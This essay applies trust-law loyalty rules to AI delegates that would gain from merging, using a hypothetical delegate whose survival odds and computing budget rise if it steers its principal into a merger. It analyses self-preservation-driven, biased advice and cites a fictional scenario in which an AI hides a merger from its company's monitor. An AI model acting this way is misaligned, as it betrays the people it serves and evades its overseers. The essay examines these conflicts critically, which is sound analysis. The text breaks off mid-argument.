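# Sole-Interest and Best-Interest Rules for AI Delegates That Would Gain from Merging

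## AI delegates, mergers and the duty of loyalty

An AI delegate is an AI system with standing authority to advise and act for one person, its principal, whose interests it must serve. If many people have delegates, the delegates will have to deal with one another, and at some point it may be more efficient for them to combine than to keep bargaining. In a merger, several delegates become, or are replaced by, a single joint agent that serves all their principals.

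A merger may benefit both the principals and the delegate, which could gain computing power or a better chance of surviving its maker's next upgrade. May a delegate that would gain from a merger bring its principal into one, or advise the principal to agree? Trust law, which governs people who manage property for others, contains an old dispute about a similar question. On the traditional view, the manager's own gain makes a deal improper whatever its merits. The legal scholar John Langbein argues that the deal should stand if the manager can prove that it was best for the person served.

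### What an AI delegate is

Early versions of AI delegates already exist. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Each agent learns its user's views through an interview, then takes part in group discussions while the user is away. The user can inspect and correct what the agent produced at any time. The argument for using delegates is that people's attention is limited, and an AI that only mediates between people still needs all of them to take part.

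In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that would process each legislative proposal and vote on it as its owner would prefer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which concerns the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people, lists among its possible remedies "AI delegates" that would faithfully represent people's interests and cope with competition better than people can.

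Habermolt's agents deliberate and Lavi's would vote, but the delegate that matters for mergers has the wider power to make agreements that bind its principal. Political theorists use the word "delegate" differently. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) explains that their delegate acts as constituents would act, while their trustee follows his or her own judgement about what is best. An AI delegate has something of both, because it serves its principal's interests and will often need judgement to do so.

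### Three forms of merger

The idea that AI systems might merge is much older than the systems. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list post, Dai (2008) started with two companies that want to cooperate, which can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, which are the losses that arise when the people who run an organization have different aims from the people they run it for.

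Dai argued that two AIs could merge without the second kind of cost by building a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their goals, then handing over all their information and physical assets to it. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

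The AIs in that argument act for themselves, whereas a delegate acts for somebody else, so the agency cost returns when the delegate agrees to the merger. Even if the joint agent carries out the agreed goal perfectly, the delegate may have accepted the wrong goal, or bad terms, because the merger suited it.

A merger could take the form of Dai's successor AI, in which the old delegates transfer what they have to a new agent and stop operating. From then on, the principals deal with the new agent.

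In another form of merger, the delegates remain separate systems but adopt a shared goal or policy. Dai suggested this for minds that cannot fuse but can modify themselves. Each would change itself to pursue the same combined utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes), perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. A principal would find this form the hardest to notice, because the delegate would keep its name, manner and memory of the principal while working for everyone in the group.

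Delegates could also pool their memory and resources until no decision belonged to any one of them. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, describes something similar. Two AIs, Deep-1 and Agent-4, form an entity made up of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, so that neither can betray the other. Deep-1 hides the arrangement from the monitoring system of the company that runs it, and the merger makes its copies vastly more intelligent. A merger can also end a delegate. In the same story, two human-run companies merge and choose one company's AI as their single flagship model, leaving the other company's AI without that role.

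Dai's weighted average presupposes goals that someone could write down and average. Delegates like Habermolt's run on large language models, which have no explicit utility function to extract, so they would have to merge more roughly, probably into a successor that its builders train or instruct on the views of all the principals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that advanced AI agents might combine into higher-level agents more easily than living things do, because they can more easily share information, replicate and update their behaviour, but it calls discussion of such emergent phenomena "necessarily quite speculative". That seems about right, since Dai offers an argument and AI Futures Project a story, and neither reports an observed merger of delegates.

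### What a principal holds after a merger

Once a joint agent exists, each principal has a weight in a sum. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out how the sum should behave when one agent serves principals with different goals and different beliefs. They looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning policies that nobody can improve for one principal without making things worse for another. If the principals share the same beliefs, a theorem of John Harsanyi's supplies the answer. The agent maximises

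w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the two principals' utilities and the weights w₁ and w₂ never change. Critch and Russell proved that fixed weights fail when the principals disagree about the facts.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to the split, although neither cares about the cake's colour.

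The agent multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal's beliefs gave to what the agent then observed. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake turns out red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice everything now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for the split, so the agent gives her everything. Critch (2017) had derived the same shift of priorities earlier that year in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

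For someone whose delegate proposes a merger, this matters in a practical way. A promised gain is an expectation, and if the delegate calculates it from the principal's own beliefs, it is only as good as those beliefs. Alice and Bob both expect 27, and one of them is certain to end up with nothing. Nor does a principal's influence stay put, since someone whose predictions turn out badly loses weight in the joint agent as time goes on. (The result also assumes that all the principals know one another's beliefs and the agent's policy, which is a lot to ask of strangers.)

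### Trustees, agents and their duties

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to use entrusted power for another person's benefit. The classic example is a trustee, who manages property that one person, the settlor, has handed over for the benefit of another, the beneficiary. If a grandmother leaves money with a bank to manage for her grandson, she is the settlor, the bank is the trustee and the grandson is the beneficiary.

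In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, take this definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of agency law. Computer scientists call any software that perceives its surroundings and acts on them an agent, so an "AI agent" may not be an agent in the legal sense.

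Agency and trusteeship differ most in how much control the person being served has. A principal can instruct an agent and end the relationship, whereas a beneficiary normally cannot give a trustee orders. An AI delegate resembles an agent as long as its principal can follow what it does and switch it off. It becomes more like a trustee as its discretion grows and its principal understands less of its work.

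Trustees and agents both owe a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to let their own interests, or a third party's, displace those of the person they serve. A trustee must administer the trust "solely in the interest of the beneficiary". Langbein (2005) quotes this rule in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* to attack the word "solely". In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai give a simple example from agency law. You send an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills you for the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has been disloyal even though you got the widgets at the price you named.

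The duty of prudence requires a trustee to manage the property with the care, skill and caution of a sensible person. An agent owes a similar duty of care, which is stricter for an agent with special skills. Someone can satisfy the duty of prudence and break the duty of loyalty, or the reverse. For example, a trustee who has the trust's house carefully valued and then buys it for himself at a fair price may have been prudent, but on the traditional view he has broken the duty of loyalty.

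Agents must also stay within their authority, which includes whatever they reasonably believe the principal wants them to do. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss tells him to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He probably has the authority to choose a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75. By the same test, a general instruction to look after someone's affairs would cover many choices, but it is much harder to believe that it covers handing those affairs to an agent that serves a thousand other principals. A careful delegate would usually have to ask first, so its advice to the principal matters as much as its power to act.

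The principal's control is also at risk. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai remarked that an AI that a human can shut down or alter seems unable to merge with one that humans cannot correct in the same way. Dai worried that controllable AIs would lose out to the others. The principal could also lose the power to dismiss the delegate, because the other parties may want that power removed before they will merge.

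Courts and legislatures made all of this law for people and firms. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent. Desai and Riedl also oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents, and instead use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. The rules on trustees and human agents are existing law, but using them to judge an AI delegate or a merger is reasoning by analogy. So is applying undue influence, the ground for undoing a consent that someone obtained by abusing a relationship of trust.

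### Ana's delegate

The argument uses one example with invented facts and numbers. Ana's AI delegate manages her contracts and savings and negotiates for her. It receives an invitation to merge with 1,000 other delegates and makes the estimates below.

| | Without the merger | With the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's position, by her own measure | 100 | 108 |
| Chance that the delegate's memory and goals survive its next replacement | 40% | 95% |
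| The delegate's computing budget | 1 | 10 |

"By her own measure" means by whatever Ana cares about, such as money or free time. Her gain is 8 per cent. The middle row concerns the day when the delegate's maker replaces it with a newer system, which may or may not inherit the old one's memories and goals.

The case would be easy if the merger made Ana worse off, since nobody thinks a delegate may betray its principal. Here the delegate estimates that she would gain 8 per cent, but its own odds of survival more than double if she believes the estimate. A slight bias in how it counts the advantages could turn a small loss into an apparent gain of 8 per cent, and Ana has no second estimate to compare.

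The figure also compares the merger only with doing nothing. A smaller merger, with 50 delegates, might have given Ana 12 per cent and left the delegate's own prospects unchanged. Riedl and Desai describe a similar case, in which a shopping agent pays $450 for an item it could have bought for $425 because its company has a deal with the seller. The buyer had set a limit of $500, so he or she sees nothing wrong.

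Whether survival or computing power can be an interest of the delegate's, as money is of a trustee's, is a separate question. If so, Ana could have the merger set aside under the sole-interest rule without anyone examining whether the 8 per cent was real. Under Langbein's best-interest rule, the merger would stand if its defenders proved that it was prudent and best for her.

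## The sole-interest rule in trust law

Section 802 of the Uniform Trust Code contains the standard American wording of the sole-interest rule: "A trustee shall administer the trust solely in the interests of the beneficiaries." The Code is a model statute from 2000 that most states have enacted with changes of their own. Section 802(b) lets a beneficiary undo a sale or other transaction with trust property if the trustee made it for his or her personal account, or if a conflict between the trustee's duties and personal interests otherwise affected it.

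Section 78 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, contains much the same rule. With a few defined exceptions, a trustee may not make any deal that puts the trustee's personal interests in conflict with the trustee's duties. Under either text, a beneficiary can win a case against the trustee without having lost anything.

Boxx (2002), in *Of Punctilios and Paybacks*, connects this strictness with the growth of trustees' powers. Early trustees mostly held title to land and had little to decide. In 1719 the British Parliament let them invest in the South Sea Company, whose shares collapsed the next year, and new laws then confined trustees to a list of approved securities. The list left trustees few chances to abuse their position, but it also limited what they could do with a portfolio. As family wealth moved from land into financial assets, trustees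 got wide discretion instead, and Boxx argues that the duty of loyalty replaced the old limits as the safeguard against abuse.

### How a claim runs

Suppose the trustee in the earlier example buys the trust's house for himself for $300,000, a fair valuation, and the beneficiary sues. According to *In breach-of-trust litigation where adequacy of fiduciary disclosure is in question*, a commentary that reprints part of Loring and Rounds's *A Trustee's Handbook* (2026), she has to prove only that the trustee dealt with the trust for himself and that its terms did not authorise him to.

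The beneficiary may have trouble finding out what the trustee has done. In a 2025 Montana case described in the same commentary, a trustee had leased trust land to an entity that employed the trustee. The beneficiaries asked for the entity's tax returns and accounts. The trustee objected and won summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. The state's supreme court disagreed, reasoning that a right to information would be useless if beneficiaries had to prove a breach before using it.

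Once the beneficiary has shown the conflict, the trustee has few defences. Good faith and a fair price are not among them, and a bank cannot rely on an internal wall between its trust and commercial departments. Lawyers call this the no-further-inquiry rule because the judge will not ask whether the house was really worth $300,000. In *Fulton National Bank v. Tate* (1966), a federal appeals court held that the beneficiary need not show that the trustee gave in to the temptation.

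The sale is voidable, so it stands unless the beneficiary chooses to undo it, a choice the trustee does not have. If the house falls to $250,000, the beneficiary can leave him with it, and if it rises to $400,000, she can take it back. The comment to the code accepts this and notes that a beneficiary will probably let a deal stand if it turned out well for the trust and badly for the trustee. She has to sue within a time limit, and until it runs out, the trustee bears the risk of a loss and cannot count on keeping a gain.

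### Which conflicts count

Under the code, the trustee's chance of defending a deal depends on who was on the other side of it.

| Other party to the deal | What the beneficiary must show | Can the trustee defend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee personally | That the trustee dealt for his or her own account | No |
| The trustee's close relatives, agent or lawyer, or a business in which the trustee has an interest that might affect his or her judgement | The connection | Yes, by proving that the conflict did not affect the deal |
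| Anyone else | That a conflict existed and affected the deal | Yes, by contesting either point |

A trustee can cite a fair price, or terms like those an independent party would have got, in defense of a deal in the middle row. The code is more lenient here than the older law. According to Boxx, courts applied the no-further-inquiry rule in full to sales to a company that the trustee substantially owned or helped to manage. Loring and Rounds regret the change.

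In other cases the outcome depends on how much the trustee stood to gain. Steve Tate, the fiduciary in *Fulton*, had been trying to swap a piece of land with the Georgia Marble Company when he became executor of an estate that leased land to the same company. The company badly needed the estate to renew its leases and would not complete the swap until the estate did so. The swap and the renewal were signed on the same day. The court required Tate to prove that he had made no profit on the swap and to hand over any profit he had made, whether or not the estate had got worse terms on the leases. The court also said that a vague or remote advantage is not enough to put a trustee's conduct in question, because otherwise the job would be too dangerous for any responsible person to accept.

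The rule sometimes produces odd results. In *Grynberg v. Watt* (1983), two trustees entered a government lottery for a land lease on behalf of their trust, and each also entered for himself. The trust won but lost the lease because the lottery allowed only one entry per participant. The court reasoned that either trustee would have had to give a winning lease to the trust, so the trust had in effect entered three times.

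A trustee can also break the duty of loyalty without profiting. In *Wiggins v. PNC Bank Kentucky* (1998), a bank managed two trusts that supported the same elderly woman and would pass to different people when she died. It spent the capital of one on her nursing home without asking a court, and the court found that it had breached its duty to the people who were due to inherit. The bank owed loyalty to two groups whose interests conflicted. A joint agent formed from Ana's delegate and 1,000 others would owe loyalty to 1,001 people.

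### Why courts refuse to look

Judges have defended the rule on grounds of temptation, concealment and deterrence. They often treat these as one argument, although an objection to one may not apply to the other two.

*Keech v. Sandford* (1726) is the case about temptation. A trustee held the lease of a market near London for a child. Before it expired, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child, but the landlord refused because a child could not be held to the terms. The trustee then took the lease himself. There was clear proof of the refusal, so nobody could accuse him of cheating, but Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, still ordered him to transfer the lease to the child and account for the profits. Lord King conceded that this might seem hard, since the trustee was the one person who could not have the lease. But he thought few leases would be renewed for children if trustees could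 keep the ones that landlords refused to renew for them.

The worry is that a trustee who could gain personally may not try hard enough for the beneficiary. No witness can say whether he might have got the lease renewed with one more visit to the landlord, and the trustee may not know either. Bogert, whose treatise on trusts Boxx quotes, wrote that a person favours his own interest "whether consciously or unconsciously", so a trustee's honesty does not excuse him. On Boxx's reading, the duty of loyalty requires removing temptation, because the law assumes that nobody can reliably resist it. The comment on section 78 of the Restatement (Third) likewise prefers "to remove altogether the occasions of temptation" rather than to watch trustees and punish those who give in.

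Another worry is concealment, where the trustee knows what he did but the court can't find out. In *Davoue v. Fanning* (1816), the New York case that established the English rule in America, an executor sold land at a public auction, and a third person bought it for the executor's wife by arrangement. The sale was in good faith and at a fair price, but Chancellor Kent held that the beneficiaries could have it set aside and the land sold again. Langbein quotes Kent's remark that there may be fraud "and the [beneficiary] not able to prove it". Lord Eldon had gone further in England in 1803, saying that no court could find out the truth in most such cases.

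The Restatement's comment gives an updated version of this reason. A trustee runs the property from day to day, usually for years, and controls the records. By the time anyone suspects wrongdoing, the evidence has probably gone, and the beneficiaries may lack the experience or money to look for it. The strength of this reason depends on how good the records and the courts are, so it could weaken over time, and Langbein thinks it has.

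The deterrence argument for the rule is about its effect on other trustees. The most famous statement of it comes from *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), which, as Langbein points out, was not about a trust. Salmon had leased a New York hotel for twenty years, with Meinhard putting up half the money and Salmon managing the business. A few months before the lease ended, the owner offered Salmon a much bigger project on the same site and the land around it. Salmon took it without telling Meinhard. New York's highest court voted four to three to give Meinhard almost half of the new venture. Judge Cardozo wrote that courts had met every request for an exception to undivided loyalty with "uncompromising rigidity", because exceptions would wear the rule away.

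This reasoning allows a court to be unfair to an honest trustee in order to deter dishonest ones. The court in *Fulton* called the rule punitive rather than compensatory, and in the *Kilmer* case of 1946 a New York judge undid a sale that he considered fair, for fear of giving less reputable executors a plan to copy. Whether the rule deters dishonest trustees is less clear. Suppose a trustee can make $100,000 from a disloyal deal and beneficiaries catch half of such deals. If he only has to give the money back when caught, his expected gain is still $50,000. Langbein quotes the legal scholar Lionel Smith making this point. So the rule may stop careful trustees from making good deals without doing much to stop dishonest ones.

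### What the beneficiary can recover

Rescission undoes the deal, so the trustee returns the house and the trust returns his $300,000. The beneficiary does not have to show a loss or a low price, but the property must still be recoverable. If the trustee has already sold the house to a buyer who knew nothing of the breach, the code protects the buyer.

Disgorgement takes away the trustee's gain, so it applies only if he made one. If he bought the house for $300,000 and sold it to the stranger for $400,000, he owes the trust $100,000, even if $300,000 was the full value when he bought it. The code also holds trustees accountable for profits from running a trust even when they have committed no breach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Duty of loyalty* requires a trustee to hand over any profit from a conflicted deal once the beneficiary has had the deal set aside.

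Blackwell, the undertaker in *Pitts v. Blackwell* (2001), a Tennessee case that Boxx describes, lost his profit in this way. He and another person managed an elderly woman's affairs, and together they moved her prepaid burial policy to his funeral home. When she died, the other manager chose the most expensive funeral Blackwell had ever provided, which cost over $18,000 more than the policy would pay. The woman plainly needed a funeral, but the appeal court allowed Blackwell only his reasonable expenses, up to what the funeral had cost him.

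Damages, unlike rescission and disgorgement, require a loss. If the house was worth $330,000 on the day the trustee paid $300,000 for it, he owes at least the $30,000 difference. Damages aim to put the trust where it would have been without the breach, and under the code the trustee owes the loss or his profit, whichever is greater. A court can go beyond that. After the painter Mark Rothko died, his executors sold his paintings in deals tainted by their own interests. In 1977 New York's highest court upheld damages based on the paintings' value at the time of the trial, which was much higher than when the executors sold them.

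### Ways out of the rule

The sole-interest rule is only a default, so the person who sets up the trust (the settlor) can authorise a conflict in advance. How clearly they must do so is disputed. Baron (1998), in *Self-Dealing Trustees and the Exoneration Clause*, says that the clause must be "explicit, clear, and unmistakable", and that a general power to manage the property isn't enough. Baron adds that even under a clear clause, the trustee may keep only the kind of profit an outsider would have made. Courts have been more willing to infer permission where the settlor chose a trustee with an obvious conflict, for example by naming one of the children as trustee of money that first supports their widowed mother and then goes to the children.

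The beneficiary can consent, before or after the deal, provided that he or she knew the material facts and the terms were fair.

A trustee who wants to buy trust property can also do so safely by asking a court first, as Kent noted in *Davoue* itself. The court then looks into the case and decides whether to let him bid. The beneficiaries get notice and a chance to object, and the court can appoint someone to speak for children. The judge applies a best-interest test. Langbein quotes the Restatement (Second), under which a court will let a trustee buy only if in its opinion the purchase "is for the best interest of the beneficiary". So a judge who would refuse to examine the sale of the house afterwards will examine it fully if the trustee asks beforehand.

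This is less inconsistent than it seems, at least given the concerns about temptation and concealment. Before the sale, the evidence is fresh, the trustee must present his case, and someone with no stake in the sale decides. But the procedure is public, slow and expensive, and an offer for a piece of land may expire before a hearing. For a small deal, the legal costs can exceed the gain. As a variant, the code lets the court appoint a special fiduciary to decide in the trustee's place.

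Legislatures have exempted classes of transaction from the rule. Under the code, a trustee can take reasonable pay, deposit trust money in a bank it operates, and lend money to the trust to protect its property, as long as the arrangement is fair to the beneficiaries. There are similar exceptions for some pooled investment funds. English courts have sometimes relaxed the rule without a statute. According to Macfarlanes' *Trustee self dealing in the light of the EF settlements cases*, they have been more flexible where the deal was genuinely in the beneficiaries' interests and the trustee could show that it was on arm's-length terms.

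### Ana's merger under the rule

Suppose that Ana's delegate owes her a trustee's duties and that its survival and computing budget count as personal interests. Under the traditional rule, she would only have to show that it took her affairs into the merger, that it stood to gain, and that she had not authorised the conflict. Better odds of survival and a much larger computing budget are hardly vague or remote gains. The merger would be voidable even if the delegate could produce a perfect record of how it worked out her 8 per cent.

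The code might protect her less. If the joint agent is a new system that takes over the delegate's memory and goals, it looks more like a business in which the trustee has an interest than like the trustee itself. That would put the merger in the middle row of the table, and the delegate's defenders could try to prove that the conflict did not affect its choice. They would then have to explain why the delegate passed over the smaller merger, which might have been better for Ana.

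Like a trust beneficiary, Ana can also wait to see how things turn out. If the joint agent serves her well, she can keep her 108. If her predictions turn out badly and she loses weight in its decisions, as Bob did when the cake was red, she can ask to get out. Any other principal whose delegate gained would have the same option, so the joint agent's membership would remain uncertain until the time limits had passed.

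The delegate could avoid all this by getting permission first. Because Ana appointed it herself and it works for her benefit, the settlor's authorization and the beneficiary's consent would both have to come from her. On Baron's test, a sign-up term letting the delegate "manage her affairs" would not cover a merger. Alternatively, someone with no stake in the merger could decide whether it was best for Ana. A person would have to bring the request, since an AI system cannot petition a court.

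If Ana has the merger set aside, the remedies fit it badly. Rescission would require separating her contracts and records from those of 1,000 other people, some of whom joined in good faith and could fairly claim the stranger's protection. If her old delegate has stopped running, there may be nothing to give back to her. A court could fairly easily take away the extra computing budget, but the delegate could not hand over its extra chance of survival to Ana. To remove that, a court would have to order the deletion of the delegate's memory and goals.

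## Langbein's best-interest rule and the replies to it

Under the traditional rule, Ana could have her merger set aside without anyone checking whether she had gained 8 per cent. Langbein's 2005 proposal would have the court check, by keeping the presumption that a conflicted act is improper but letting the trustee try to rebut it. The beneficiary would still have to prove only the conflict. The trustee would then have to prove that the act was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest, and would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

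Langbein was writing about banks and family trustees, so whether his premises hold for an AI delegate is a separate question.

### What the trustee would have to prove

Langbein's redraft removes the word "solely" and requires a trustee to act in the beneficiaries' best interest. A trustee who has acted partly for himself can then defend the deal by showing that it "was prudently undertaken in the best interest of the beneficiaries".

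The trustee who bought the trust's house for $300,000 would need more than a valuation. He would also have to show that the trust had a reason to sell, and probably that he had looked for other buyers. Boxx (2006), in *Distinguishing Trustees and Protecting Beneficiaries*, points out that the best-interest test is stricter than a fairness test. A fair price can satisfy a fairness test, but a court asking about best interest would also consider, for example, whether the beneficiaries wanted the property sold.

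The court would judge the deal by what a prudent trustee would have thought at the time, so the trustee can keep the house even if it rises to $400,000 a few years later. An honest belief that the deal was good is no defense if a prudent trustee would have refused it.

Some critics feared that judges would have to guess at trustees' motives. Langbein answers that most evidence about motive is objective, such as a tax bill that forced the sale. In sales of land or family businesses, the usual subjects of these lawsuits, the brokers, appraisers and lawyers can also testify. This answer works well for large sales but less well when a trustee consulted nobody.

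A court or legislature could ask for "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary one in civil cases. American law requires it before a judge may enforce an improperly signed will. Langbein sees less need for it with trustees, because a trustee is usually alive to testify and the person who made the will is not. But the trustee also profited from the deal, and the beneficiary may know very little about it, so someone could accept Langbein's rule and still want the higher standard.

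Langbein would also change who pays for the lawsuit. Normally a beneficiary who sues and loses bears her own costs, which might discourage her from challenging a trustee who would have a defence under the best-interest rule. If the trustee could sensibly have asked a court for approval beforehand and did not, Langbein would make him pay her reasonable costs. A settlor who preferred the strict rule could still write it into the trust.

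A 1925 statute lets English judges excuse trustees who acted honestly and reasonably. Langbein does not think this solves the problem. He cites a 2002 study that found no reported English case in which a trustee had used the statute to escape liability for breaking a core duty such as loyalty. The statute also doesn't require the judge to ask whether the deal was best for the beneficiary.

### Are most conflicts harmless?

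Bogert thought it impossible for anyone to act fairly for himself and for a beneficiary in the same deal. Langbein calls this "simply wrong" and says most people do something similar every day. Langbein's dentist, for example, tells him he needs a $1,000 gold crown, then supplies it at a profit. The law could remove the conflict by requiring one dentist to diagnose and another to treat, but every patient would then pay for two examinations.

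Instead, the law allows the conflict of interest but punishes abuses of it. In 1992 undercover investigators found evidence that Sears garages in California and New Jersey were selling customers unneeded repairs. Sears took a $27 million charge to settle the claims.

Trust law also tolerates many conflicts of interest. English law traditionally made trustees work without pay because every fee comes out of the trust, but American law allows reasonable pay, on the theory that beneficiaries are better off with a paid professional than without one.

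In the early twentieth century, American banks made mortgage loans, divided them into pieces and sold the pieces to the trusts they managed. This spread each trust's risk. Each bank was technically selling its own property to its trusts, so under the sole-interest rule a beneficiary could have handed back any piece that lost value, leaving the bank with the loss. Banks would have stopped offering the arrangement or charged extra to cover that risk. Most courts that heard such cases declined to apply the rule.

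Nearly all states now let a trustee put trust money into mutual funds run by its own corporate group, which earns fees from the funds as well as from the trust. The financial industry lobbied for these laws. Langbein, who discloses that he has advised a large mutual fund organisation and helped draft the Uniform Trust Code's version, doubts that lobbying explains them. He points out that other rules that cost banks money have survived, and that the Department of Labor, which he considers less exposed to the industry's influence, created a similar exemption for pension plans in 1977.

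Leslie's *Trusting Trustees* (2005) describes the same statutes as part of a troubling trend, because they let trustees profit without the settlor's knowledge or authorisation. Leslie also doubts that competition keeps trustees honest. A patient who distrusts a dentist can find another, but a trust beneficiary usually cannot sell her interest or dismiss the trustee without cause.

Langbein relies partly on reputation. The lawyers who draft trusts deal repeatedly with the same local banks, so a bank that treats beneficiaries badly should lose business. He reports Leslie's answer that these lawyers hope the banks will send them clients and so have a reason to please the banks.

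Langbein accepts that some conflicts deserve a ban because they are both dangerous and hard to detect. His examples are an athlete who bets on his own team's games and a lawyer who represents both sides in a lawsuit. The dispute is whether trustees are more like the athlete or the dentist. The exceptions Langbein collects are decent evidence that they are more like the dentist. But in each one a court or legislature had considered a whole class of deals and found it safe enough, so the exceptions are weaker evidence about an unusual deal that nobody has considered before.

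### What courts can now find out

Langbein's most persuasive argument is historical. Judges settled the sole-interest rule in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when the English Court of Chancery, which dealt with trusts, was very bad at finding facts. Witnesses did not testify at a trial. Lawyers had to write out their questions before hearing any answers and could question each witness only once. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor was the only judge, and he had many other duties. Langbein calls the rule "Bleak House law", after the Dickens novel about an endless Chancery suit.

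Between the 1820s and the 1930s, reformers in England and America introduced public trials with live witnesses and cross-examination in these courts, and improved their existing methods of making each side disclose evidence before trial. In *Holder v. Holder* (1967), England's Court of Appeal doubted that Lord Eldon's pessimism about finding the truth still justified the rule, because judges now inquire into people's knowledge and intentions almost daily.

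Trustees' record-keeping has improved as well. A bank's trust department has to document its decisions for its own staff and its regulators, and courts resolve doubts against a trustee whose accounts are poor. The Uniform Trust Code requires trustees to tell beneficiaries about important matters without being asked. Langbein admits that records will not reveal all misconduct and that amateur trustees keep worse ones.

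Langbein also thinks the old argument is illogical. He objects that, because some trustees might hide their wrongdoing, courts refuse to examine even deals in which nobody has hidden anything. This objection is less convincing, since a judge who finds no sign of concealment cannot be sure that nothing was hidden.

Better evidence also does little to reveal the effect of temptation. In *Keech*, modern records might have shown how often the trustee visited the landlord, but not how much more often he would have visited if he could not have taken the lease himself.

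A court can examine only the deals that somebody challenges, and some beneficiaries are too young, too ill or too poorly informed to challenge one. Langbein replies that the same people have to enforce the duty of prudence, yet a trustee accused of carelessness can defend himself on the merits. He borrows Lionel Smith's example of a pedestrian on a crossing, who is extremely vulnerable to motorists but protected only by the ordinary law of negligence. The comparison leaves out motive, because a disloyal trustee profits from the beneficiary's loss and a motorist gains nothing by hitting a pedestrian.

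### Four deals the rule would undo

Langbein's third premise is that the strict rule discourages trustees from making deals that would help beneficiaries. In his first example, a hypothetical, a trust has to sell a Monet to pay taxes, and the trustee sends it to Sotheby's. The trustee would like to bid, but he doesn't because, if he won, the beneficiaries could later take the painting back or claim his profit on a resale.

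Suppose one collector would pay up to $10 million for the painting and the next-highest bidder up to $9 million. If the trustee can't bid, the painting sells for a little over $9 million. If the trustee can bid and is willing to pay $11 million, it sells for a little over $10 million. By keeping the trustee out, the rule costs the trust about $1 million.

The traditional objection to letting a trustee bid, which Langbein quotes from Scott's treatise on trusts, is that a trustee who hopes to buy cheaply may discourage other bidders. This is far-fetched at Sotheby's, since the world's museums and dealers will not ignore a Monet because the trustee runs it down. But Langbein concedes that the danger can be serious when an executor auctions farmland. An executor who wants the farm has little reason to look around the county for rival bidders, and may know that the land is about to be rezoned.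 Langbein would let the executor bid and then make him prove that he had promoted the sale vigorously. The sole-interest rule can be absurd, as it is for the Monet, but the usual case is probably closer to the farm.

In *Boardman v. Phipps* (1967), a trust owned just over a quarter of a private company's shares. Two men acting as agents for the trust made a plan to reorganise the company, which required buying more shares. The trust declined to buy them, so the agents bought them with their own money, using information they had acquired while representing the trust. The plan worked, and all the shareholders gained, including the trust. The House of Lords made the agents hand over the profit on their own shares but approved generous pay for Boardman, a solicitor, for his professional work.

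Langbein thinks this judgment gave the trust an unjust windfall. Under his rule, the agents could have kept their profit by proving that the plan was prudent and best for the trust. A defender of the decision could answer that agents who hope to buy the shares themselves may not argue very hard for the trust to buy them. Langbein's rule would at least let a court ask whether the agents had held back in this way.

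The estate in *In re Kilmer's Will* (1946) had to sell a commercial property to pay taxes. An investor named Cohen offered more than the appraised value. Ely, one of the executors, thought Woolworth would pay even more and asked his colleagues to turn Cohen down. They agreed on condition that Ely would buy the property at Cohen's price if Woolworth did not want it and Cohen did not renew his offer. In effect, Ely gave the estate free insurance against a lower price. Neither buyer came forward, so Ely had to buy the property. Years later some beneficiaries sued, presumably because it had gone up in value, and the court undid the sale.

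The judge feared that a dishonest executor could copy the arrangement by inventing a better buyer to get rid of a real one. Langbein finds this wholly improbable and calls Baron gullible for endorsing the decision. Such a scheme is possible, but the estate would still have received the price an outsider had offered. It would have lost only if the property had become more valuable in the meantime, or if Cohen would have paid more.

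In *In re Will of Gleeson* (1955), a farm owner had leased her land to a man named Colbrook for two years and named him as her trustee. She died fifteen days before the next planting season, and he renewed the lease to himself for another year. He told two of the beneficiaries and argued that good tenants were hard to find at short notice. The court did not question his honesty but gave the trust his profits from the crop.

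According to Langbein, the lesson for trustees is to let the land lie idle. That is a little unfair, because Colbrook could have refused the trusteeship and stayed on as the tenant, although somebody else would then have had to become trustee and sign a lease within a fortnight. Under the best-interest rule, he would have had to show that the rent was right and that he had either looked for other tenants or had no time to.

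In all three court cases, the fiduciaries had told their colleagues or some of the beneficiaries the relevant facts in advance. This disclosure makes the results seem harsh, but it also makes the cases a poor guide to trustees who keep quiet. Langbein argues that the good deals lost under the strict rule outweigh the harm it prevents, and he supports this with cases rather than figures.

### How trustees would respond

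A made-up example illustrates what his argument depends on. The earlier trustee could make $100,000 from a deal and faced an even chance of a lawsuit. Under the strict rule, he expects to keep $50,000 whether the deal is good or bad for the trust.

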